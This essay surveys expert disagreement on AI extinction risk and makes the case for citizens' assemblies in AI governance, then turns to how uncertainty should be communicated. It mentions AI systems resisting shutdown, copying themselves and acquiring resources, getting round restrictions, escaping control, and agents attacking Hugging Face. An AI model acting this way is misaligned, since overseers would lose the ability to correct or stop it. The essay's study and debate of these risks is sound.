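People can give a probability without knowing why others worry. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how well they knew eight technical terms. Four came from AI safety:

- the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests;
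- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors;
- instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on;
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

The other four came from ordinary machine learning. The table gives six of the eight.

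| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Empirical risk minimisation (machine learning) | 43% |
| Markov random fields (machine learning) | 41% |

Instrumental convergence matters most here because it is the usual reason for thinking that an AI system might resist human control without being programmed to. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the name.

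Some experts who did not know the term "instrumental convergence" still had the idea, just as some members of the public knew that chatbots make things up but did not know the word "hallucination". About 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence means. Four in ten were also unfamiliar with two standard machine learning terms, so the experts' gaps in vocabulary were not limited to AI safety.

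Field took the common objections to AI safety from 42 interviews with AI experts, turned them into statements and asked people whether they agreed:

- 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated;
- 42% agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about;
- 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own;
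- 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly.

Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least one person in six must have held this view while also thinking that such AI was too distant to worry about. They may have had other catastrophes in mind. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Fewer researchers might call advanced AI distant today. In the Cybernews poll, which used a broader definition of human-level AI, 22% thought it already existed and 24% expected it within two years.

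Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated, to trust that an AI could be turned off and to want advanced AI sooner. People who saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop drives of its own, favoured caution and knew more of the safety terms. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

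Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. This applies the deficit model to researchers instead of the public, and the evidence for it is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The influence may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on the subject, and there were probably only seven of them, because their average answers to all nine statements are exact multiples of one-seventh.

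Field also tested the idea directly by giving each participant one of four texts at random. Three warned about the dangers of AI or other new technologies, and were written by Stuart Russell (co-author of a leading AI textbook), the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Still, the result provides no evidence that researchers are sceptical merely because they haven't read the right article.

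### What happened when opponents spent weeks on it

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, ran a tournament in which 169 people discussed threats to humanity over several months. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting world events) put it at 0.38%.

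In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group were AI specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. Over eight weeks, each person spent 25 to 100 hours reading, writing and arguing with the other side. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

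The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. They disagreed mostly about the longer run, including how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well people would respond as dangers appeared. The sceptics expected slower change and wanted much stronger evidence for such an extreme outcome.

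The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a large fall in population or widespread misery, within the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

Because the institute picked people with firm and opposite views, we can learn little from its study about how discussion would affect researchers who are still undecided. It does show that people can discuss the risks at length and in good faith, understand each other, and still disagree. But the participants came away with a much clearer idea of where they disagreed, which would be useful to anyone who has to brief the public.

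Few researchers ever spend that long on the subject, but their conferences now seem to make some room for it. *Humanity faces existential risk from gradual disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, appeared in 2025 in a section for opinion papers at ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, according to the bibliography of *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026). One accepted paper shows that reviewers will consider the argument, but it doesn't show how many people at the conference read it.

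### Researchers in public

People who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, according to a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr. Then, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, publicly agreed while still employed there and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%.

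*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, filmed interviews with 22 people and had released 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported on the series. The people in those 12 interviews all worked or had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Palisade warns that they are not representative, because it found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

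Their estimates of the risk are hard to compare. In the interviews, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the chance at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Treating the three estimates as answers to the same question misrepresents how much the researchers disagree.

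Details also get lost quickly when others repeat an estimate. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", meaning by 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which criticises the estimate, gave the date as 2030.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Such automation might start an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who have seen more of the newest systems but also work for firms that benefit from seeming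 close to a breakthrough. The question had reached a wider audience by September 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame covered a paper in which more than 20 researchers reported that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028.

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, outside scientists will find it harder to take part in the discussion because they will not have seen the systems being discussed.

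Governments have set up bodies in which scientists must agree on a common account of the evidence. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 members to summarise the evidence but not prescribe policy. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* set aside an hour on 6 July 2026 for the panel to present its annual report in Geneva. Governments and accredited organisations could attend, and the UN planned to stream the event, but nobody could take part purely as a private citizen. The attack on Hugging Face began five days after the scheduled presentation, so an annual report can quickly become out of date.

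The advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) include both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI should be treated as a normal technology. Advisers need not agree with every line, but both men had a chance to object to the text before it was published, whereas people who sign an open letter usually agree with it already.

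### Why many keep quiet

Contracts are one reason staff at AI companies stay silent. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused anyway. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it.

Ordinary confidentiality terms still cover the most useful information. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objecting that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. They argued that whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws mostly cover illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal. Confidentiality may help explain why insiders so often give probabilities.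 A researcher can announce a 10% chance of extinction without revealing a trade secret, but may not be free to describe what an unreleased model did in a test.

Speaking out can also cost researchers money. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares in Anthropic had vested. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how it affected the company. He was 75 and among the most famous scientists in his field, and a junior researcher with a mortgage has less freedom. Others stay because they think they can do more good inside. Nanda said in his Palisade interview that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Someone who believes this about their work has a reason not to risk their job by speaking out.

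Some researchers also fear feeding hype, because people can suspect their warnings of being marketing, as happened with the 2023 statement. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers were right to be suspicious, since the company pays her. A warning that proves wrong may also make people less willing to believe the next one.

All this evidence comes from people who eventually spoke. It shows that the pressures are real, but not how many researchers are holding something back or what they would say. Some researchers who stay silent may think the risk is small and not worth arguing about.

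### The reply that there is already too much talk

Shendruk, a sceptic, argues instead that "p(doom)", the industry's nickname for the probability of extinction, has the authority of a statistic but no data behind it, and that it distracts from what is really going on. The first point is right if readers take Hubinger's 10% for a measurement. But 10% is clearer than "a real danger", which one listener might take to mean 1% and another 50%. It is a mistake, though, to give the number without the reasons for it.

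Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, raises a more serious objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says scientific claims must be falsifiable, and predictions of extinction give critics too little to test. Nobody can run the experiment, and if humanity survives to 2036, that won't disprove a forecast that gave extinction by then a 10% chance. Individual steps in the argument are easier to check. For instance, evaluators can test whether an AI system resists being switched off, which is why the forecasters in the 2023 study chose a crux of that kind.

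Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, disputed a scenario some researchers imagine, in which an AI designs a virus that kills everyone. He said that making a virus depends on the right order, temperature and surroundings at every stage, and that if designs worked so easily, developing drugs would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought a much smarter system could get round the practical obstacles by tricking a person into doing the work. Their exchange is more useful to an outsider than two estimates of the probability of catastrophe would be, because their disagreement depends on questions that biologists can help to answer.

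Other critics worry about who benefits from the warnings. They argue that talk of doomsday could distract from harms that are already happening and lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI". On this point, he and the other side disagree less than it appears in public. Concentration of power was also one of the most common concerns in the 25 interviews about intelligence explosions, and most of the interviewees took that prospect very seriously.

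## Arguments for and against giving the public a larger part

The public has a strong claim to decide how much danger from advanced AI is acceptable, but a weak claim to judge what a particular system is likely to do. Many advocates of public forums accept this division. They argue that people deserve a say in risks that others impose on them (legitimacy), that citizens know things experts miss (knowledge), and that policy made without the public provokes a backlash (stability). These arguments would justify different forums. A government that cared only about stability, for example, might accept a forum that calmed people down without changing anything.

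### Legitimacy

The legitimacy argument has three premises: advanced AI exposes people to serious risks they did not choose, people exposed to such risks deserve a say in the decisions that create them, and elections and markets do not currently give them that say.

It is easy to show that people bear risks from AI that they did not choose, even without any view about extinction. Someone who has never used a chatbot may lose her job to one. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, makes the point about people who are not online at all but whose schools, hospitals and employers AI already affects. (Tim Davies works for Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI.)

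The claim that people put at risk by a decision deserve a say in it is too broad. Someone who opens a café puts the café next door at risk, but nobody thinks she must ask its owner first. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, argue that democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. Opening a café is not such a decision, and neither are most software updates. The case for a public say is also stronger when the harm can't be undone. Courts can compensate the victims of a faulty product and voters can remove the government that approved it, but neither remedy works after a permanent loss of control over AI. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, said on Japanese television that any irreversible damage by AI would be very bad, "whether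 or not it causes extinction".

People can have a say without having a veto. Patients waiting for a drug that AI might help discover would suffer from a delay they did not choose, so they deserve a say on the same grounds as people who fear a catastrophe.

Elections give people some influence over AI, but not much. Voters choose between candidates who differ on dozens of issues, and Jain's poll found that few voters treat AI as a priority. People in Kenya don't vote for the politicians who regulate companies in California. Lam and Solomun conclude in *Reclaiming Democracy* that elections alone no longer guarantee inclusive government. Customers can stop paying for a product, but people who never bought it don't have that power. The Business Times' *Want to solve deepfakes?* recommends assemblies as a bridge between treating people as voters and treating them as consumers.

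Specialists often leave the public out when they discuss who should act. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) complained in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* that Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus had both asked Congress for a new agency to regulate AI without mentioning the public. Three years later, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, made the same complaint in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* about a statement signed in July 2026 by more than 200 economists and AI researchers. She points out that the signatories call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act and mention society only as the beneficiary.

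The complaint is a little unfair, because a regulator that answers to an elected government is one way to give the public a say. It is fairer as a description of what happens now. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, says that small groups inside AI companies often decide how AI systems may behave, out of public view.

### Knowledge

Advocates of a larger public role argue that citizens notice harms and trade-offs that experts miss. They also argue that how much risk to accept is partly a question of values, on which experts have no special authority.

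Experts can miss important facts, as they did in Cumbria, north-west England, after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Radioactive caesium fell on the hills, and the government restricted the movement and sale of sheep. Officials told farmers that the restrictions would last about three weeks, but they lasted for years. Scientists had based the estimate on how caesium behaves in clay soils, while the hills were mostly acid peat. When researchers tested a treatment on sheep in fenced plots, farmers objected that hill sheep lose condition in pens, and the researchers eventually abandoned the experiment. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and described the case in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992).

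People who live with AI may know things about it that its developers miss. Davies describes a 2025 project for Britain's Department for Education in which teachers ran classroom discussions about AI. More than 1,000 students contributed over six weeks, and they stressed the relationship between students and teachers. A developer testing whether a chatbot explains fractions correctly could easily overlook that relationship. According to Davies, the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result of the project. Siu thinks companies miss such things because of internal blind spots and the pressure to compete.

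In these examples, the farmers knew about sheep and the students knew about school from experience, but nobody has lived with an AI system more capable than any human expert. Citizens therefore have much less to add about whether such a system would escape control than about how AI affects their work or their children.

The claim about values carries over to advanced AI more easily. Two researchers can agree that a project has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and still disagree about whether to go ahead, because one cares more about the diseases it might cure. More research into AI will not show who is right. Rose concludes that the public should define values and priorities while experts handle the technical side.

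Facts and values are harder to separate in practice than Rose's summary implies. Someone has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough to stop a project. Requiring a lot of evidence favours the developer, while requiring little favours people who fear an accident. A scientist who calls the evidence "insufficient" may therefore be making a choice that the public would want to make itself.

### Stability

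According to the stability argument, if companies and governments settle AI policy without the informed consent of the people it affects, those people will turn against it and may eventually overturn it. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies warns that efforts to deploy AI and efforts to govern it both risk a backlash. Rose compares AI to social media, which companies deployed quickly while politicians failed to act, until unexpected consequences made the public angry with both.

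A backlash could draw on widespread discontent. Davies cites a 2025 survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 70% of people across 42 countries considered AI regulation necessary, and British surveys in which the share wanting AI laws rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. But people who want regulation do not necessarily want to help write it. Rose himself mentions a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI, so a well-run expert agency might satisfy many people who want regulation.

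Rose's most striking evidence that participation rebuilds trust comes from Taiwan, where Tang introduced new digital tools for consulting the public and trust in the government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. But other events during those years could explain much of the rise. In 2014 students occupied parliament over a trade deal with China, in 2016 voters replaced the government, and in 2020 the country contained Covid-19 better than almost any other.

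Rose also hopes that listening to the public will "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". It might do the opposite, since people who learn more about AI may want less of it. A sponsor who values participation only for the support it produces would then have a reason to stop listening, while anyone who accepts the legitimacy argument would have to continue.

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Tang, extends the argument to international policy, where a slowdown will not last if each company or country expects the others to break it. The essay compares the situation to the stag hunt from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each would prefer a share of the stag, and settles for the hare only after losing trust in the others. The stag stands for a slowdown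 long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country can gain by racing on.

If that is right, the competitors need assurance more than force. Landemore and Tang think assurance requires a way to verify what everyone is doing and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and national governments.

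The comparison works only if every competitor would prefer a shared slowdown to a lead. A government that thinks catastrophe very unlikely may prefer the lead even if it trusts its rivals completely, and no witness would change that preference. An assembly also has no inspectors, so although it could vouch for the fairness of a limit, people with access to the data centres would have to check that companies kept to it.

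### Competence and speed

Many people know too little about AI to judge a safety test. At the start of a forum, a hundred people chosen by lottery would probably score no better on the Rutgers quiz than the adults who took it.

Participants might do much better by the last day of a forum, as the residents on Cambridge's review board did over four months. Siu, who has organised hundreds of deliberative polls, says that participants become better informed and better at weighing trade-offs. Davies says much the same of the People's Panel on AI, whose members spent four days following Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 and questioning experts who had been there. Both are judging their own organisations' work, so a before-and-after test would be better evidence than their praise.

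Organisers can also give citizens a task that needs less expertise. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions" (documents that set out how an AI model should behave) from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. A government centre would test how models trained under each one performed. Companies could ignore the council's choice but would then lose federal contracts.

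This is a sensible way to divide the work, although council members would still depend on experts to tell them what each choice would lead to. The scientists in Cambridge at least agreed on what the experiments involved, but experts on advanced AI disagree about what the systems will be able to do. Some of those who know most about the systems are not free to describe them.

Critics also doubt that deliberation can keep up with the technology. *Institutional Coordination for AI Governance* uses the term "exponential gap" for the growing difference between how fast technology changes and how fast institutions respond. An assembly that takes months to recruit, brief and hear its members could not have responded in time to the July attack on Hugging Face.

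*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks and argues that an assembly should not have to do all of them. Xiyue considers assemblies well suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Xiyue considers them badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and special knowledge and may involve information too dangerous to share. For emergencies, Xiyue recommends that an assembly set limits beforehand, within which officials can act quickly. This answers much of the objection that assemblies are too slow, because people's views on acceptable risk probably change more slowly than AI models do. For example, an assembly could decide in January what a company must prove before training a dangerous system, without knowing which system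 the company would propose in June.

Landemore's answer is to work at several speeds. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do, and produce a draft within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions with each other, and citizens' assemblies would revise or replace it if time allowed. Landemore acknowledges a weakness in the fast stage. She cites an investigation by The Economist of 25 AI models, whose apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. If such models summarise what humanity wants, the summary may reflect the models' values more than people's. The companies that own the models also have a stake in the result.

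Some advocates of public deliberation welcome the delay it can cause. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation may be a way to intentionally slow decisions just enough to make them legitimate and safe. But deliberation delays AI development only if companies have to wait for it to finish.

### Mandate and manipulation

Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians* proposes replacing elected politicians altogether with citizens chosen by lottery. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* accuses her of trying to rescue democracy by "wringing the democracy out of it". The accusation has some force, because citizens whom the lottery passes over would have no vote on who serves and could not remove or punish someone for a poor decision, as voters can with a legislator.

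The usual proposals for AI are more modest. Elected officials would have to adopt Frazier's council and its purchasing rule, and could repeal them. Landemore's global constitution for AI would have no legal force, and she compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained its influence over decades. A forum without binding power answers the mandate objection, but it does less to satisfy the legitimacy argument, since people may have a say that nobody has to act on. One compromise is for legislators to keep the final decision but give public reasons whenever they reject a recommendation.

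The objection is weaker across borders, because no elected body represents everyone whom advanced AI might harm. In 2023, Landemore, Sorota and Tang called for the United Nations to commission a global assembly, because they saw the UN as the most likely source of legitimacy in world affairs. Even then, the assembly's mandate would come through governments, many of which did not win a free election.

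The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for concentrating on deliberation and selecting citizens by lottery. It recommends studying the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Trade unions and political parties can keep pressing the same demand for years after an assembly would have disbanded.

The organisers of a forum can also steer it, because they choose the question, the briefing materials and the experts. A group asked to decide how a company should label its chatbots will not discuss whether the company should build them. Siu's laboratory at Stanford runs forums with Meta, and she reports that participants were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed. That finding may be accurate, but it also suits a company that makes chatbots. Landemore has herself advised an OpenAI programme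 on public input.

Davies argues that inclusive participation makes governance harder to capture. This is plausible, since a lobbyist can cultivate a committee for years but has little time to win over people who serve for a few weekends. However, a sponsor can still influence the organisers. Landemore, Sorota and Tang propose separating the body that commissions the assembly from the groups that run it, and including former assembly members in its governance. But those groups would also include AI leaders, who would be helping to design a process for regulating themselves.

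Good design cannot remove the problem entirely, so people need other ways to object. Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argues for strengthening the public's ability to contest decisions outside voting and deliberation. Court cases and protests are examples. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam warn that online platforms can generate engagement that has no real influence unless institutions commit to acting on it.

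### Unequal voices and lasting disagreement

In "Against Deliberation", Sanders (1997) objects that people do not enter deliberation as equals, though she concedes that opposing it "seems irrational", since deliberating means finding reasons that fellow citizens can accept. She cites research on American juries, where men and people of higher status tended to talk more and to become forepersons. If listeners mistake confidence for good judgement, deliberation can make existing inequality look like the result of reasoning. Scudder (2015) explains that Sanders and the philosopher Iris Young objected to rules that admit only rational argument, because such rules favour people already in power and exclude those who speak with emotion or rhetoric.

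The danger is acute in discussions of AI, where specialists talk in probabilities and technical terms. An engineer will usually sound more authoritative than a worker paid to label violent images for training AI, even when the subject is the worker's own job. Davies lists data labelling workers, indigenous communities and older people among the groups missing from global discussions of AI. The Institute for Human Rights and Business likewise finds, in *AI backlash is brewing*, that those most exposed to harm are underrepresented.

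Organisers can use quotas to bring such people into the room, and facilitators can make sure everyone speaks, but neither can make the others listen. Sanders wanted more room for "testimony", in which people tell their own story without having to turn it into an argument. Forums can include testimony, and the knowledge argument is a good reason to do so, but members still have to weigh reasons or vote once everyone has spoken. The alternatives to a forum are no more equal, since a written consultation favours confident, educated people at least as much, and lobbying favours those who can pay for it.

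Another criticism concerns sponsors who accept the deficit model. Wynne's farmers show why explaining the science may not persuade people to accept the experts' view. They were distrustful partly because officials had confidently told them something false, and a clearer leaflet about caesium would not have restored their trust. Even perfect understanding may not resolve a disagreement, as it did not among the forecasters who debated AI for eight weeks in 2023.

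Wynne's criticism shows that information cannot be relied on to produce agreement, but a forum can be useful without agreement. People who disagree about the chance of a flood can still agree to inspect the dam. Similarly, most AI researchers want more safety research, even though they disagree about the risk of human extinction from AI. If a forum's members cannot agree on what to do, they can vote and publish the minority's reasons.

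### A training run whose developers disagree

Suppose a company wants to train a system far more capable than its existing ones. It asks ten senior researchers how likely the system is to escape human control with disastrous results. Seven say 1% and three say 20%, so the median is 1% and the mean is 6.7%. Should the company be allowed to go ahead?

The legitimacy argument applies in full because everyone is exposed to this risk, including people in countries where the company sells nothing. The disagreement among the researchers strengthens the argument, because nobody can honestly tell the public that the risk is negligible when three of the ten put it at 20%. If all ten had good evidence for a figure of one in a billion, society could leave the system's safety to engineers and inspectors, as it does with a new bridge.

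The knowledge argument shows where citizens can help, because the question of permission contains several smaller ones.

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Do the company's existing models resist being switched off? | Engineers and independent evaluators, by testing them |
| Why do the three researchers say 20%, and what evidence would change their minds? | Specialists on both sides |
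| How large are the likely benefits, and how much would a delay cost? | Specialists, such as doctors and economists |
| What chance of catastrophe is worth taking for those benefits? | The public |
| While specialists disagree, must the company prove that the system is safe, or must its critics prove that it is dangerous? | The public |
| What should staff do if the system attacks outside computers during training? | Staff and officials, within limits the public has set beforehand |

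No formula settles whether to use the median or the mean. A company that uses the median ignores how worried the three researchers are. Better tests may eventually show who is right. Until then, someone has to decide whether a minority's warning is enough to stop the project, and that depends on how cautious people want to be.

In the September interview, Tang welcomed the growth of AI's abilities but wanted ways to check for damage to keep pace. Tang compared AI tools to vehicles ranging from bicycles to rockets. In Tang's view, translation is known to be safe and should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for systems even less understood than rockets should go to safe uses instead. By that standard, the company should not train its system yet. An assembly might disagree. One member may accept a 1% risk because her son has an incurable disease, while another who understands the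 evidence equally well may think that no company has the right to gamble with other people's lives at any odds.

Members could also approve training with conditions, allowing it in stages with independent tests after each stage and a duty to stop if the system resisted being switched off. Engineers would then have to say whether the tests could detect the danger in time. If the tests could not, members would need to reconsider.

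The company and the government both have reasons to want a public rule, since it could make decisions about the project more stable. If the company goes ahead on its own authority and causes an accident, voters may demand a halt to harmless systems as well. If the government forbids the project without explaining why, the company and its customers will press for a reversal. But the rule would have to bind the company's rivals too, and it would need careful wording. If disagreement among researchers were enough to stop a project, companies would have a reason to consult only optimists, so evaluators would need to choose the researchers themselves and question them confidentially.

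## Stating uncertainty about AI plainly

Experts can usually say how uncertain a figure is without losing people's trust, as long as they express the uncertainty in numbers. In experiments with roughly 20,000 people, mostly about official statistics and Covid-19, giving a range next to a figure reduced trust little or not at all, while a vague remark that the figure was uncertain reduced it more. Forecasts about AI are a harder case, because the experts disagree with each other and nobody can check most of their figures for years. People also easily leave out the assumption behind a date, or the scoring rule behind a test score, when they repeat the number.

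### Why experts are unsure

In the example of the planned training run, seven researchers put the chance of disaster at 1% and three put it at 20%. The company could truthfully tell the public that the risk was "about 1%", "between 1% and 20%" or "uncertain". None of these statements would explain why the researchers are unsure, and people need to know why to work out what would help.

Some uncertainty comes from chance. Even if evaluators knew that a model tries to get round its restrictions in three runs out of 100, they couldn't say whether it would do so in the next run. Until they have done enough tests, they are also unsure about that rate. This second uncertainty is epistemic, since more tests would reduce it.

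Official statistics have the same problem. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) mentions a fall in British unemployment of 119,000, plus or minus 96,000. Although the fall had already happened, statisticians could not know its exact size because they had surveyed only a sample of the population.

Experts who disagree may each be confident. A range of 1% to 20% from ten researchers could mean that all ten are unsure which figure is right, or that seven are confident in one and three in the other. More tests might help if all ten are unsure. If they are split, the public would do better to hear both groups explain their reasoning.

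A measurement can be precise but wrong, like a reading from a thermometer hanging in the sun. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, separate "direct" uncertainty, about the number itself, from "indirect" uncertainty, about the evidence behind it. Statisticians can often calculate a range for direct uncertainty, but that range usually leaves out indirect uncertainty, which they have to convey by listing caveats or rating the evidence.

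### Ranges, words and ratings

A numerical range is short and precise, but it is only as good as the assumptions behind it. Words such as "likely" or "possible" are easier to say, but people differ widely in what they take them to mean. To deal with this, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, gives its words fixed meanings. These are the main ones:

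| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The scale keeps the IPCC's authors consistent, but readers can still interpret the same phrase differently. *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people's interpretations of the IPCC's phrases varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. Writers who use the scale should therefore print the percentages next to the words.

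The scale would also suit some AI risks badly. In the survey of December 2024, AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, which an author could call "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. Though technically correct, the term would mislead almost everyone, because people take "very unlikely" to mean they can stop worrying. Nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. When an outcome is very severe, it is better to give the number than to describe the probability in words.

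A probability also doesn't show how good the evidence for it is. The IPCC therefore rates confidence separately, from "very low" to "very high", based on the amount and quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Medical researchers use a similar system called GRADE, which rates evidence from "very low" to "high". By such standards, forecasts of human extinction from AI would probably get the lowest rating, since there are no past cases and experts are divided.

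The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 described in words how experts disagreed about the chance of losing control of AI within several years. It reported that some thought this implausible, others thought it likely, and still others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the outcome would be so severe. This is fair to all of them, but "some" could mean three people or 300, and "modest" is just as vague.

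### Do experts expect AGI in 2050?

Many forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament and the 2023 debate on AI risk, now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked the panel how likely it was that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in what year this would happen if it did.

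The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming it did, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

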